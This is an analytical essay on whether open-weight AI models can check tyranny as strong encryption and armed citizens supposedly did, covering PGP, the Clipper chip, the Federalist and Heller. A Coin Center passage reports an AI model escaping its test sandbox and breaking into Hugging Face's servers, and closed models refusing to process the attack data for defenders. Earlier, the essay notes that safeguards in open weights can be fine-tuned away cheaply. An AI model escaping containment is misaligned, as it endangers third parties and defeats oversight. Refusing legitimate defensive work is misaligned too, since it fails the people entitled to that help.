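# Encryption and Armed Citizens as Precedents for Open-Weight AI as a Check on Tyranny

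## Open weights and the two historical comparisons

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify on their own hardware, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some defenders of these models say they will protect people from tyranny, meaning rule by a person or group that has escaped legal and political limits. They usually cite one of two precedents. One is strong encryption, which spread in the 1990s although the US government tried to hold it back. Its supporters credit it with limiting surveillance ever since. The other is private gun ownership, which, according to a long American tradition, deters a government from oppressing its citizens.

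### What weights are

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers start out random and the output is gibberish, but training changes them in small steps until the output is useful. The final numbers are the weights, and they determine how the model generates its outputs, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the result is a file, and Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that another copy costs almost nothing.

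A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, so customers send requests and receive answers without handling the weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the host monitor and limit use, detect unusual activity, cut off accounts, improve safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The host can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

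The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 as a hosted service. Axios noted at the time, in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, which allowed developers to do all three.

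A person who holds the weights can run the model on a private machine, so documents and questions never pass through another company's servers. The holder can also fine-tune the model (train it further on extra data), for instance to handle a minority language or draft legal papers. They can compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that uses other software, and share the altered version. None of this requires the developer's permission, and the developer may never find out about it.

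Holders can also remove safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that filters outside the model, which screen its inputs and outputs, are trivial to switch off. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take more work to remove, but enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo them in any model, and people have already made thousands of open-weight text models with the safeguards disabled. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing this to one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute, the processing power used to train or run a model. If a government pressures a developer to make a model refuse certain political questions, users can therefore train the refusal out, but a criminal can also train out a refusal to help break into a bank.

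Downloading a model's weights does not give the holder everything the developer has. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, divides an AI system into eight components, including the weights, compute, training data, source code and the people who do the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay by a blogger who is neutral on whether to restrict open-weight models, adds that people who have such a model can use it but cannot improve on it the way a frontier laboratory (one that builds the most capable models of its time) would. They also have to find the compute to run it.

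### Why nobody can recall a published copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that is downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If that release had turned out badly, OpenAI could have stopped offering the model, but it could not have changed or removed the copies on other people's machines.

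Taking a model down from the main sites still has some effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look, while a determined person can get the file from anyone who stored or reposted it. Copies also become hard to recognise. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese open-weight models with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. A crew can find and remove a radio on a cell tower, but a model may have been renamed and built into another firm's product without any disclosure of its origin.

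All of this applies only to copies already in circulation. A government that cannot recall them may still be able to stop developers from releasing new models.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

The launch of Kimi K3 started a political dispute over these properties. The model performed nearly as well as the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and officials in Washington returned to the idea of restricting Chinese models, which the administration had dropped the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several earlier plans, including an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. On 22 July, by Stout's account, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 through distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs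 of Fable, a closed model from the American company Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions within hours. Officials also discussed a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of such models, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed it over the weekend but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The administration backed off. In late November it had still not restricted any Chinese model, and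 officials were considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose which ones they use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

The signatories concede that the original developer cannot control weights after their release, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likewise wrote on 27 July that nobody can withdraw them. Amodei also denied ever having sought a ban. The signatories asserted that wide access makes AI safer and helps defenders more than attackers, but Amodei doubted both claims.

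The letter's signatories worry about concentration, by which they mean a small number of companies controlling a technology that others depend on. They do not discuss tyranny. Their precedent is open-source software, the free and publicly readable code that now runs most of the internet. The comparisons to encryption and firearms come instead from essayists, bloggers and gun-rights advocates.

### The two arguments

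Bedor's blog post *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* responds to the Kimi K3 dispute. It describes how the US government tried in the 1990s to limit encryption software such as PGP with export controls (rules that require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go abroad), and how the software spread around the world anyway. Bedor concludes that open AI is coming whatever policymakers want. That is a forecast about distribution, and the argument needs further premises to show that open AI would protect against tyranny. The full argument from encryption runs as follows.

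1. The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading and failed, because anyone could copy the software.
2. People who had strong encryption could keep their messages from the state, and this limited surveillance.
3. Anyone can copy open weights too.
4. So open-weight AI will spread despite governments, and it will limit what they can do to the people who have it.
5. Therefore open weights will limit tyranny.

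The other comparison, an argument from arms, combines ideas from two sources. Technologists tend to defend their freedom with the First Amendment, which protects speech. In *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, the gun-rights group Open Source Defense argues that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, fits better as technology grows more dangerous, because it accepts that arms are dangerous and spreads them widely anyway. Boyle (2025), writing for the investment firm a16z, had already stretched the amendment in this direction in *The Right to Bear Technology*. She treats all technology as a form of force and holds that the right to speak weakens without the means to enforce it, but her essay is about American technology in general and does not discuss open weights.

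1. Where many citizens hold arms, oppressing them is costly, and this deters governments from trying.
2. Arms have this effect because they are in many private hands and the state has no monopoly on them.
3. Advanced AI is a source of power, as arms are, and open weights put it in many private hands.
4. Therefore widely held AI will deter oppression.

A related argument uses the language of gun rights but is about defence against criminals rather than governments. Astral Codex Ten records the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", and Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, opens a critique of open release with the saying about the good guy with a gun. Someone could believe that open models help a hospital fend off hackers and still doubt that they would do anything to restrain a government.

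### What makes an analogy strong

In both arguments, the reason to expect a certain result in a new case is that a past case with the same feature had that result. The inference is good only if the shared feature produced the result. A peppermint is white like an aspirin tablet, but it won't relieve a headache, because aspirin doesn't work by being white.

Critics have tested the industry letter's software precedent in a similar way. Nobel and colleagues observe that openness in ordinary software mainly meant access to the source code. Publishing an AI model's weights leaves the compute, the data and much else under the control of whoever had them before, so openness may spread power less in AI than it did in software. Wroe argues, in a passage that Open Forum's *Balance of terror* reprints, that open code became safer because many people found and fixed its flaws, whereas security experts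 most fear deliberate misuse of AI, which extra reviewers do not fix. Public release alone therefore does not establish that open weights will bring the same benefits as open software such as Linux, though neither criticism shows that open weights are a bad idea.

### Three claims that need separate support

People who use the comparisons tend to conflate three claims: that governments cannot contain the tool, that it gives private use, and that it gives countervailing power. Private use means that the owner benefits from the tool without the state's knowledge or permission, regardless of what tools the state has. Countervailing power is the ability to resist a stronger party or make it harder for that party to act. A precedent can support one of these claims and provide no evidence for the others.

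Encryption is a better guide than firearms to whether open weights can be contained. Controls on encryption failed because software can be copied freely, and so can weights. Stout contrasts weights with quantum computers, which need refrigerators, shielding and other bulky equipment that an inspector can trace. A factory-made rifle is closer to a quantum computer, because somebody has to manufacture each one and hand it over. A reader who commented on the Open Source Defense essay drew the same distinction, saying that encryption won its political fight less through legal argument than because it was impossible to stop. The comparison with encryption is good but incomplete, since a few programmers could write an encryption program, while only a few organisations can train a frontier model. The spread of a tool also doesn't show that it protects anyone, since computer viruses are hard to contain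 too.

Astral Codex Ten is discussing private use when it describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be its user's property and contrasts "free yeomen" with "corporate serfs". Its immediate concern is the rules companies set, but the point also applies to states. Suppose a journalist uses a model at home to sort through leaked files. No provider has a log for the police to demand, and the journalist loses nothing if the police own a better model. Encryption offers a similar benefit because breaking a message without the key would take more computing power than even a government has. Open weights have no equivalent protection. The journalist's privacy depends on the machine staying in safe hands and on the model being good enough for the job, so encryption's record doesn't show that this privacy would hold.

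Countervailing power differs from both in that it depends on what the other side has. Encryption is weak evidence for it, because a dissident whose messages are unreadable can still go to prison. People cite firearms to support this claim, and if armed citizens do deter governments, they do it by making repression dangerous for the soldiers and police who would have to carry it out. A defender of the comparison has to explain how a downloaded model would have a similar effect, and also has to account for the models that a government keeps for itself. Anthropic's Amodei suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry, for drones, surveillance and repression. Against such a state, last year's open weights on a citizen's home computer would still work as well as they ever did, but how much power they gave the citizen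 would depend on how far they were behind the state's model and how much compute each side had.

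## The argument from encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in code first had to agree on a secret key, and they needed a safe way to deliver it. Governments had couriers for this, but most other people did not. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key and only the holder of a matching secret key can open it. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical way to do this, called RSA after their initials. Until the early 1990s, public-key encryption was used mostly by large corporations and government agencies, according to Hidden Heroes' *The Crypto Wars*.

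The US State Department put encryption software on its Munitions List, which consists mostly of weapons, so nobody could export it without a licence. The programmer Philip Zimmermann (1995) explained in *Author's preface to the book* that licences were hard to get for any software whose encryption the government could not easily break. Americans could still use any encryption they liked inside the country.

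### Zimmermann's reasons for writing PGP

In the 1980s Zimmermann worked for the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign while keeping a day job as a software engineer. In *The Early Roots of PGP* he dates his idea for an encryption program to 1984, when he wanted to protect human rights abroad and grassroots political groups. He rushed to finish the program in 1991 because of Senate Bill 266, an anti-crime bill with a non-binding clause asking makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when authorised by law. He feared that software like his would soon be illegal. He recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001) that he missed five mortgage payments while writing the program.

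On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent the program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for grassroots political organisations. The other posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, with the label "US only". Zimmermann thought the label would keep the posting inside the country, but it was only advisory and the program went abroad. The Senate clause failed soon afterwards. By September 1992 volunteers from several countries had helped Zimmermann produce a second version in about ten languages.

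Zimmermann's *Why I Wrote PGP*, written in 1991 and updated in 1999, mainly argues that computers remove the labor that once limited surveillance. To read someone's paper mail, an official had to intercept the letter and steam it open, so governments did this only when a case seemed important. Zimmermann compares this to catching fish one at a time with a hook and line. Computers can scan everyone's email for keywords without anybody noticing, which he compares to driftnet fishing, and he expected speech recognition to make the same thing possible with phone calls. Privacy would therefore disappear without any change in the law unless people encrypted their messages.

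Zimmermann also argued that people with nothing to hide should use encryption. Envelopes don't arouse suspicion, because nearly everybody uses them. If everybody encrypted their email, the people who needed secrecy would not stand out, and a government would find it harder to outlaw encryption. "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy," he wrote. The slogan about outlawed AI that Astral Codex Ten records has the same form, and both adapt an older slogan about guns.

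This is mainly a claim about private use. Zimmermann wanted to give people back the privacy they had before the telephone, when they could hold a conversation behind the barn. He also said that PGP was good for preserving democracy. His reason, given in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2021), was that political opponents of an autocracy can hardly organise if it can watch all their communications. On this view, private messages make resistance possible, but people still have to carry it out.

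### How PGP protects a message

Suppose that Ana wants to write to Ben using PGP 2.6.2, the version in use in late 1994.

1. Ben's copy of PGP creates two matching keys. He publishes one and keeps the other secret on his computer.
2. Ana's copy computes a short fingerprint of her message with a method called MD5 and encrypts the fingerprint with her own secret key. The result is her signature.
3. The program compresses the message and signature with ZIP, which makes them smaller and removes repeated patterns that could help a codebreaker.
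4. It generates a random one-time key, 128 binary digits long, and uses this to scramble the compressed file with a fast cipher called IDEA.
5. It encrypts the one-time key with Ben's public key, using RSA, and attaches it to the scrambled file. RSA is too slow to be practical for the whole message.
6. Ben's copy uses his secret key to recover the one-time key, unscrambles the file and decompresses it. It then uses Ana's public key to check that the fingerprint matches, which shows that she sent the message and nobody altered it.

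RSA relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. In a toy version, Ben picks two prime numbers, 2 and 11, and multiplies them to get 22. He then needs two more numbers whose product leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (2 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 10. The numbers 3 and 7 work, because 3 × 7 = 21. Ben publishes 22 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To send him the number 4, Ana computes 4³ = 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. Ben computes 20⁷, divides by 22 and gets the remainder 4, Ana's original number. In general, Ana encrypts a message m as c = mᵉ mod n, and Ben recovers it as m = cᵈ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. In the example, n is 22, e is 3 and d is 7.

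An eavesdropper who sees 22, 3 and 20 can work out Ben's secret number by splitting 22 into its two primes. This is quick for 22, but when the primes have around 150 digits each, no method published in the 1990s could do it in any useful time. Guessing the one-time key is no easier, because a billion computers, each trying a trillion keys a second, would need more than ten billion years to try them all.

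The secrecy comes from the keys, so Zimmermann could publish the whole program without weakening it. He chose methods from the open scientific literature because other experts had already tried to break them. But PGP doesn't hide who is writing to whom, and it doesn't help if the police seize Ben's computer and make him unlock it. Ana also has to be sure that the public key she has is really Ben's. In PGP 2.0, Zimmermann addressed this by letting users sign the keys of people they knew, so Ana could rely on a friend who had vouched for Ben's key.

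### The investigation and the printed source code

US Customs took an interest soon after the second version came out, and Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation under the Arms Export Control Act. His defence was that he had not exported anything. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that he maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself. The Irish Times's *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes his lawyer, Philip Dubois, as saying that Zimmermann "gave it to friends" and never exported it intentionally. In 2021 Zimmermann wrote that he had hoped PGP would reach people abroad whose governments threatened them, a hope somewhat at odds with the "US only" label. He wrote that he could not admit this during the investigation because it would have helped prosecutors prove intent.

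While the case was open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. The State Department had already allowed the export of another book containing encryption code, and Zimmermann reasoned that it would be politically difficult to forbid the export of something anyone could find in a library. A reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. This would not work with a large AI model, because a trillion weights, printed at 2,000 to the page, would fill 500 million pages.

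PGP's source code could also teach people to write strong encryption software of their own. Zimmermann says that Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, told him in 2004 that PGP had worried the agency because it feared many people would learn this from the code. A model's weights, by contrast, do not teach their holder how to train the next model.

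On 11 January 1996 the prosecutor, William Keane, wrote that the government would not prosecute Zimmermann, and gave no reason. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law, or that the government might have feared a court would rule either that posting software on an American site was not an export or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. Keane told the Wall Street Journal that people should not conclude that the internet was "now free for export", a remark that McCullagh (1996) passed on to a mailing list. The decision not to prosecute did not establish that anyone else could do what Zimmermann had done.

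### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, an encryption chip for telephones called the Clipper chip. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme to make calls more secure while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement. The chip used key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key.

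The NSA designed the Clipper chip's cipher and kept it secret. Each chip would receive its own key at the factory. *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993), a technical summary, explained that the government would split this key between two escrow agencies. During a call, the chip would transmit the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority to listen would collect both parts of the chip's key and combine them to decrypt the key for the call.

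Officials wanted this because the technology that protects business secrets and personal privacy can also protect terrorists and drug dealers, as the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) put it. To promote the chip, the White House directed the Attorney General to buy encryption devices as needed to preserve lawful surveillance, using money from a Justice Department forfeiture fund.

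Zimmermann doubted that the programme would stay voluntary, since it could be fully effective only if people had no other encryption to use. In 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said the bureau would have to ask for legislation if Clipper failed to win public support and other encryption shut out FBI wiretaps. Zimmermann made a broader objection in discussing a 1994 law that required phone companies to build wiretapping access into their switches. Wiretaps still required a court order, but he pointed out that the equipment could last for generations and the law could change overnight, so a later government could use the same equipment under looser rules.

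AT&T built Clipper into some of its secure phones, but the computer industry opposed the chip and few customers outside government wanted it. By 1996 officials had turned to other escrow schemes, which also failed. In late 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength, and the change took effect in 2000. Zimmermann attributes the change to the spread of PGP and to years of public protest and industry pressure. A lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had also put the export controls in doubt.

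In July 2026, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, likened the dispute over open-weight AI to the one over encryption, and noted that the effort against encryption never led to an outright ban. Encryption survived export licensing, the voluntary Clipper chip and the threat of stricter rules, so its history is weaker evidence about what would happen if a government made it a crime to release or possess open weights.

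### Open weights as the next dispute

Around the time the controls ended, the technologist Anuradha Weeraman ordered a CD of the free operating system OpenBSD for delivery to Sri Lanka. It came with a T-shirt showing the source code of an encryption program written in Germany. American law would have classed the same code as a weapon if it had come from the United States. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) concludes that the controls only restricted American vendors and their overseas customers, because strong encryption was already available abroad. Weeraman sees the same mistake in a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department, which required an American AI laboratory to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in California, could use its newest models.

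The argument from encryption is about containment, so it applies to AI only if people can get a comparable model elsewhere. In 2026 they often could, because Chinese companies were publishing strong models, but those companies could decide to stop.

Other writers use the encryption dispute to show that the government has overreacted to open technology before. Matthew Petti's November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason begins with the government's attempt to treat encryption as military technology. Petti then recalls a Microsoft executive who in 2001 called open-source software an "intellectual-property destroyer", and describes the campaign against open-weight models by China hawks and AI safety advocates as the same struggle. He defends private use, meaning the freedom of companies and individuals to choose a model and run it on their own computers. *Open-Source AI is a National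 Security Imperative*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, also counts encryption as an open-source success even though it frustrates the US government. Both pieces could be right that open technology is valuable to businesses and to the country even if open weights do nothing to restrain a tyrant.

### Gladstein's case for local models

Alex Gladstein is the chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents living under authoritarian governments. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy in November 2026, he asks readers to imagine a dissident alone at her laptop who needs AI to plan a protest before morning. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her questions go to a company that can read them. A government can ask the company for them, or a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Gladstein adds that large AI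 companies comply with government requests to stay in business in some countries. She may not be able to open an account anyway, because closed models generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts.

If a dissident runs an open-weight model on her laptop, her questions stay there. Gladstein concludes that open weights are the only way for dissidents, journalists and election monitors to use AI without exposing their plans. The reasoning is close to Zimmermann's. When millions of people send their questions to a few companies, a government can search them in bulk, as it can search unencrypted email. A company that protects its records today may be unable to do so under the next government.

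Gladstein is right that a model running on a laptop without an internet connection sends nothing to anyone. But an assistant that searches the web or emails supporters uses the network, and the police may be able to see that activity. They may also find a plan stored on the laptop if they seize it. Gladstein acknowledges that local AI is at an early stage and that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need.

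The Human Rights Foundation describes its interim compromise in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026). Activists can choose a leading closed model, whose provider can read what they write, or a model running in a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a cloud computer that its operator cannot look into. The foundation likens this to Signal, a messaging app whose end-to-end encryption lets only the sender's and recipient's devices decrypt a message. The protection differs somewhat because Signal's servers never hold the keys to a message, whereas the cloud computer has to decrypt a question before the model can answer it. The activist therefore depends on the chip maker having sealed the environment properly. If it has, a dissident can use AI privately without running a model at home. Someone still has to supply the model, and the foundation hopes that open-weight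 models will be widely available in this form.

Gladstein also claims that "no one can stop you" from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. A government that filters the internet can block the site, though people could still pass copies around. The same essay warns that the death of open weights would be a catastrophe for human rights, which seems to conflict with that claim. Both statements can be true if existing copies will survive but developers could stop releasing new models. According to the Journal of Democracy essay, when Jensen Huang briefly resigned as head of Nvidia in November 2026, people in the industry feared that the company's support for open weights might dwindle. PGP did not need a corporate backer, since Zimmermann wrote the first version with no funding.

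### Coin Center and the Clipper chip

Van Valkenburgh, Agrawal and Pieper (2026) make the clearest use of the Clipper episode in *America Should Out-Open China*, written for Coin Center, an American group that defends cryptocurrency in policy debates. They argue that criminals and hostile states would never have volunteered to use a chip the government could unlock, because they could already get strong encryption without government access, so the chip would have weakened only its users. They think the same will happen with AI if rules restrict the models that law-abiding people use while attackers ignore them.

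Its example is a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from its isolated environment during a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but they refused to process the attack commands. Hugging Face finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, so the attack data and compromised passwords never left the company.

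The incident is good evidence that a closed model's refusals can hinder a defender. It is less similar to Clipper, which was a problem because the government could listen in, whereas these models declined to do a task. An AI company could fix the refusals by giving trusted security teams fuller access, but the teams' questions would still pass through its servers. The argument also assumes that unrestricted tools will keep up with restricted ones. Strong encryption remained useful for years after its publication, but an open-weight model may fall behind if closed models improve and nobody releases a successor.

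Coin Center sees open AI, encryption and cryptocurrency as parts of one fight over whether lawful technology may exist without a "government-accessible chokepoint". It expects unrestricted tools to keep spreading despite attempts at containment, and it wants people to be able to run a model privately without continuing permission from its creator. It accepts that criminals will benefit, but considers concentrated power more dangerous than a handful of criminal syndicates. Removing the chokepoint would take away one means of controlling people, but it would not give them countervailing power.

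### Gladstein's claim about the balance of power

Gladstein claims that AI will help people resist. The Journal of Democracy essay argues that nobody can fight a dictator who has AI without having AI too. The Human Rights Foundation article goes further and predicts that activists will become much stronger, "maybe even asymmetrically so". Tyrants already have publicity firms, designers, bankers and investigators, and dissident groups typically have none of these, so an AI assistant that can do some of this work helps dissidents much more than it helps tyrants. In *HRF's Alex Gladstein Discusses AI and the Future of Human Rights* (2026), an interview the foundation published, Gladstein says that Putin already has "armies, banks, lawyers, design firms", and that people will soon have almost all of that too.

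The argument is plausible for the work of lawyers and designers, but an AI assistant does not give anyone an army. The argument also leaves out work that only states do on a large scale, such as watching crowds and censoring the internet, where AI may greatly strengthen a tyrant. Gladstein accepts that China uses AI for surveillance and censorship. The history of PGP does not settle whether AI helps citizens or the state more, because extra computers did not help governments read PGP messages, but they do let governments run more copies of an AI model, or a better one.

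## The argument from an armed citizenry

The comparison with firearms is a claim about countervailing power. Its classic statements are in *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed US Constitution. Opponents feared that the new federal government would raise an army and turn it on the states. Madison and Hamilton thought this very unlikely, but they explained why such an attempt would fail.

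### Madison's arithmetic

Madison's *The Federalist 46* (1788) treats fighting as a last resort. Before a federal government could build a dangerous army, voters would have to elect traitors for years, and the states would have to keep supplying the soldiers who would attack them. Meanwhile, people would refuse to cooperate with federal officers, state legislatures would obstruct them, and the states would coordinate a plan by letter. Madison called the idea of a federal army of conquest extravagant, but he assumed one for the sake of argument and compared the numbers on each side.

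1. No country can keep more than about one in a hundred of its people in a standing army, or one in twenty-five of those able to bear arms.
2. In the United States of 1788, that meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers.
3. They would face a militia, a force of part-time citizen soldiers, of nearly half a million men with their own officers.
4. The militia would therefore outnumber the army by between seventeen and twenty to one, and Americans had recently defeated the British army.

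Madison expected the people would never pay for a large permanent military. He was right for about a century and a half, according to a commentary titled *Federalist No. 46* on the website of the gun-rights scholar David Kopel.

The first step matters most for AI. Madison could estimate the army's maximum size because soldiers come from a limited population. A government that uses AI for surveillance or to fly drones can expand its force by buying more compute, so its population no longer sets the limit. Half a million people with a downloaded model would have no useful advantage in numbers over a government that could run fifty million copies, so a defender of the comparison would need a new calculation.

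### A militia with governments behind it

Madison relied on the state governments as well as on numbers. The half million would be "united and conducted by governments possessing their affections and confidence". He made the same point about Europe, where kings were afraid to let their subjects have arms. He thought it uncertain whether Europeans could free themselves with arms alone. If they also had local governments of their own choosing, and militia officers appointed by those governments, he was sure that every tyranny in Europe would soon fall.

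Hamilton, in *The Federalist 28* (1787), described what would happen without that organisation. When rulers betray the people, he wrote, the people fall back on an original right of self-defence. But if the rulers of a single state seized power, its districts would have no governments of their own to organise resistance. Citizens would have to take up arms "without concert, without system, without resource", and the usurpers could often crush the resistance before it got started. In a small territory, the usurpers would also hear of a plot quickly and could send troops straight to it.

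Hamilton thought a federation was safer because each state legislature could spot the danger early, make a plan, pool its people's resources and coordinate with other states. He also thought the country's size would help, because a state subdued by a federal army could rise again once the army marched on to the next. He did not favor uprisings in general, and much of the same essay defends the federal government's need for troops to put down insurrections.

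People who download open weights are like Hamilton's unorganised citizens. Each has a tool, but they have no officers or common plan, and most have never heard of each other. A model could help them organise, for instance by translating messages or drafting a strike schedule, but it can't make strangers trust one another. Madison's militia depended on people trusting the governments that led it.

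An institution that runs a model on its own computers fits Madison's argument better. Suppose a state's attorney general is suing the federal government and uses AI to search two million documents. Federal officials could press the supplier of a closed model to cut the state off, but if the state held the weights, they would have to find another way to stop the search. This is a real advantage of open weights, but it comes from the state having lawyers, a budget and a court to go to. It would be just as large if only a few hundred institutions, and no private citizens, had the weights.

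The states are less independent than Madison expected. Dorf on Law's *The Resurrection of Second Amendment Insurrectionism is "Ted Cruz Crazy"* (2013) notes that the Militia Act of 1903 put state National Guard units under joint state and federal control, and concludes that a war between state militias and the federal army has not been realistic since then.

### The Supreme Court on militias and tyranny

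The Second Amendment, ratified in 1791, begins by calling a well-regulated militia necessary to the security of a free state and then protects the people's right to keep and bear arms. Some judges and scholars read it as a right to own weapons for use against a tyrannical government. Critics call this the insurrectionist theory, a name from Dennis Henigan's *Arms, Anarchy and the Second Amendment* (1991). Henigan objected that the theory amounts to a constitutional right of all citizens to rebel. In *The Wrongly Read Right* (2025), McLeod and Jones argue that such a right would conflict with several other parts of the Constitution. They think the amendment was an attempt to commit the country to a system of defence in which many citizens took part.

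In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down the capital's ban on handguns and held that individuals have a right to keep a gun for self-defence. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, defined the militia as all able-bodied men, whether or not a state had organised them, and wrote that such men are "better able to resist tyranny" when trained and organised. He argued that the founders wrote the right into the Constitution because they feared that the federal government would destroy this citizens' militia by disarming it.

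*Retail Rebellion and the Second Amendment* suggests that the right in *Heller* may extend to some forms of self-defence against the government. The article also points out that this can be ugly in practice, since a revolutionary act often amounts to someone shooting a police officer.

In *Death to Tyrants* (2008), the law professor Williams argues that the Supreme Court praised the right to resist in *Heller* but made it useless. He writes that citizens would need to train together and carry modern military weapons to have any chance against an army. The Court accepted that states may ban private military companies, and it denied that people have a right to weapons such as the M-16 rifle. It conceded that small arms may be no use against bombers and tanks, but held that this doesn't change what the Second Amendment means.

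Williams traces the problem to a change in guns. In the eighteenth century soldiers and hunters both carried single-shot flintlocks, so the gun a man kept at home was also a military weapon. This is no longer true, partly because the law restricts military arms and partly because armies now rely much less on hand-held weapons. Hamilton gave an early statement of the same condition in number 29 of *The Federalist Papers*, where he wrote that an army could never threaten liberty while a large body of citizens was "little, if at all, inferior to them in discipline and the use of arms".

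Open weights meet part of Hamilton's condition better than modern rifles do, because a citizen can download the same model as the government but can't buy the government's tanks. The government would still be well ahead, since it has more computers and may have unpublished models.

The legal dispute does not settle whether the argument from arms is sound, because armed citizens might succeed or fail at deterring a government whether or not the constitution gives them a right to rebel. The argument requires evidence that arms have made oppression harder or riskier for governments, and neither *The Federalist* nor *Heller* offers much beyond the example of the Revolutionary War.

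### Orwell's rule about cheap weapons

George Orwell made a version of the argument that does not depend on American law. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), written two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, he complained that hardly anyone was asking how difficult the new bombs were to make. He proposed as a general rule that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as "inherently tyrannical weapons", and muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

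Orwell's main example was the musket, which was fairly effective and so simple that people could make it almost anywhere. He credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The breech-loading rifle was more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so even poor nations could get it and fight for independence. After that, he thought, every advance in weapons favoured the state over the individual. He expected the atomic bomb to continue the trend, because only three or four countries had the industry to build one.

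Orwell had no doubt that the rule had exceptions, and he said that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He also wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have ended the centralised police state, but it might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

Whether AI is cheap depends on whether one is copying, running or training it. Copying a model costs almost nothing and a laptop can run a small one, but running a large one at full speed takes servers that few households own. Orwell was asking about manufacture, and by that standard a frontier model is much closer to a battleship than to a musket, because training is so expensive. Defenders of open weights can reply that people never needed to manufacture rifles, only to get hold of them, and that Orwell himself counted smuggling in the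 rifle's favour. But a smuggled rifle stayed useful for decades, whereas a model may be outclassed within months if no successor is released.

The rule is also about the dominant weapon, the one that determines who wins, so a cheap but second-best model would not help citizens as the musket did.

### Tanks or muskets

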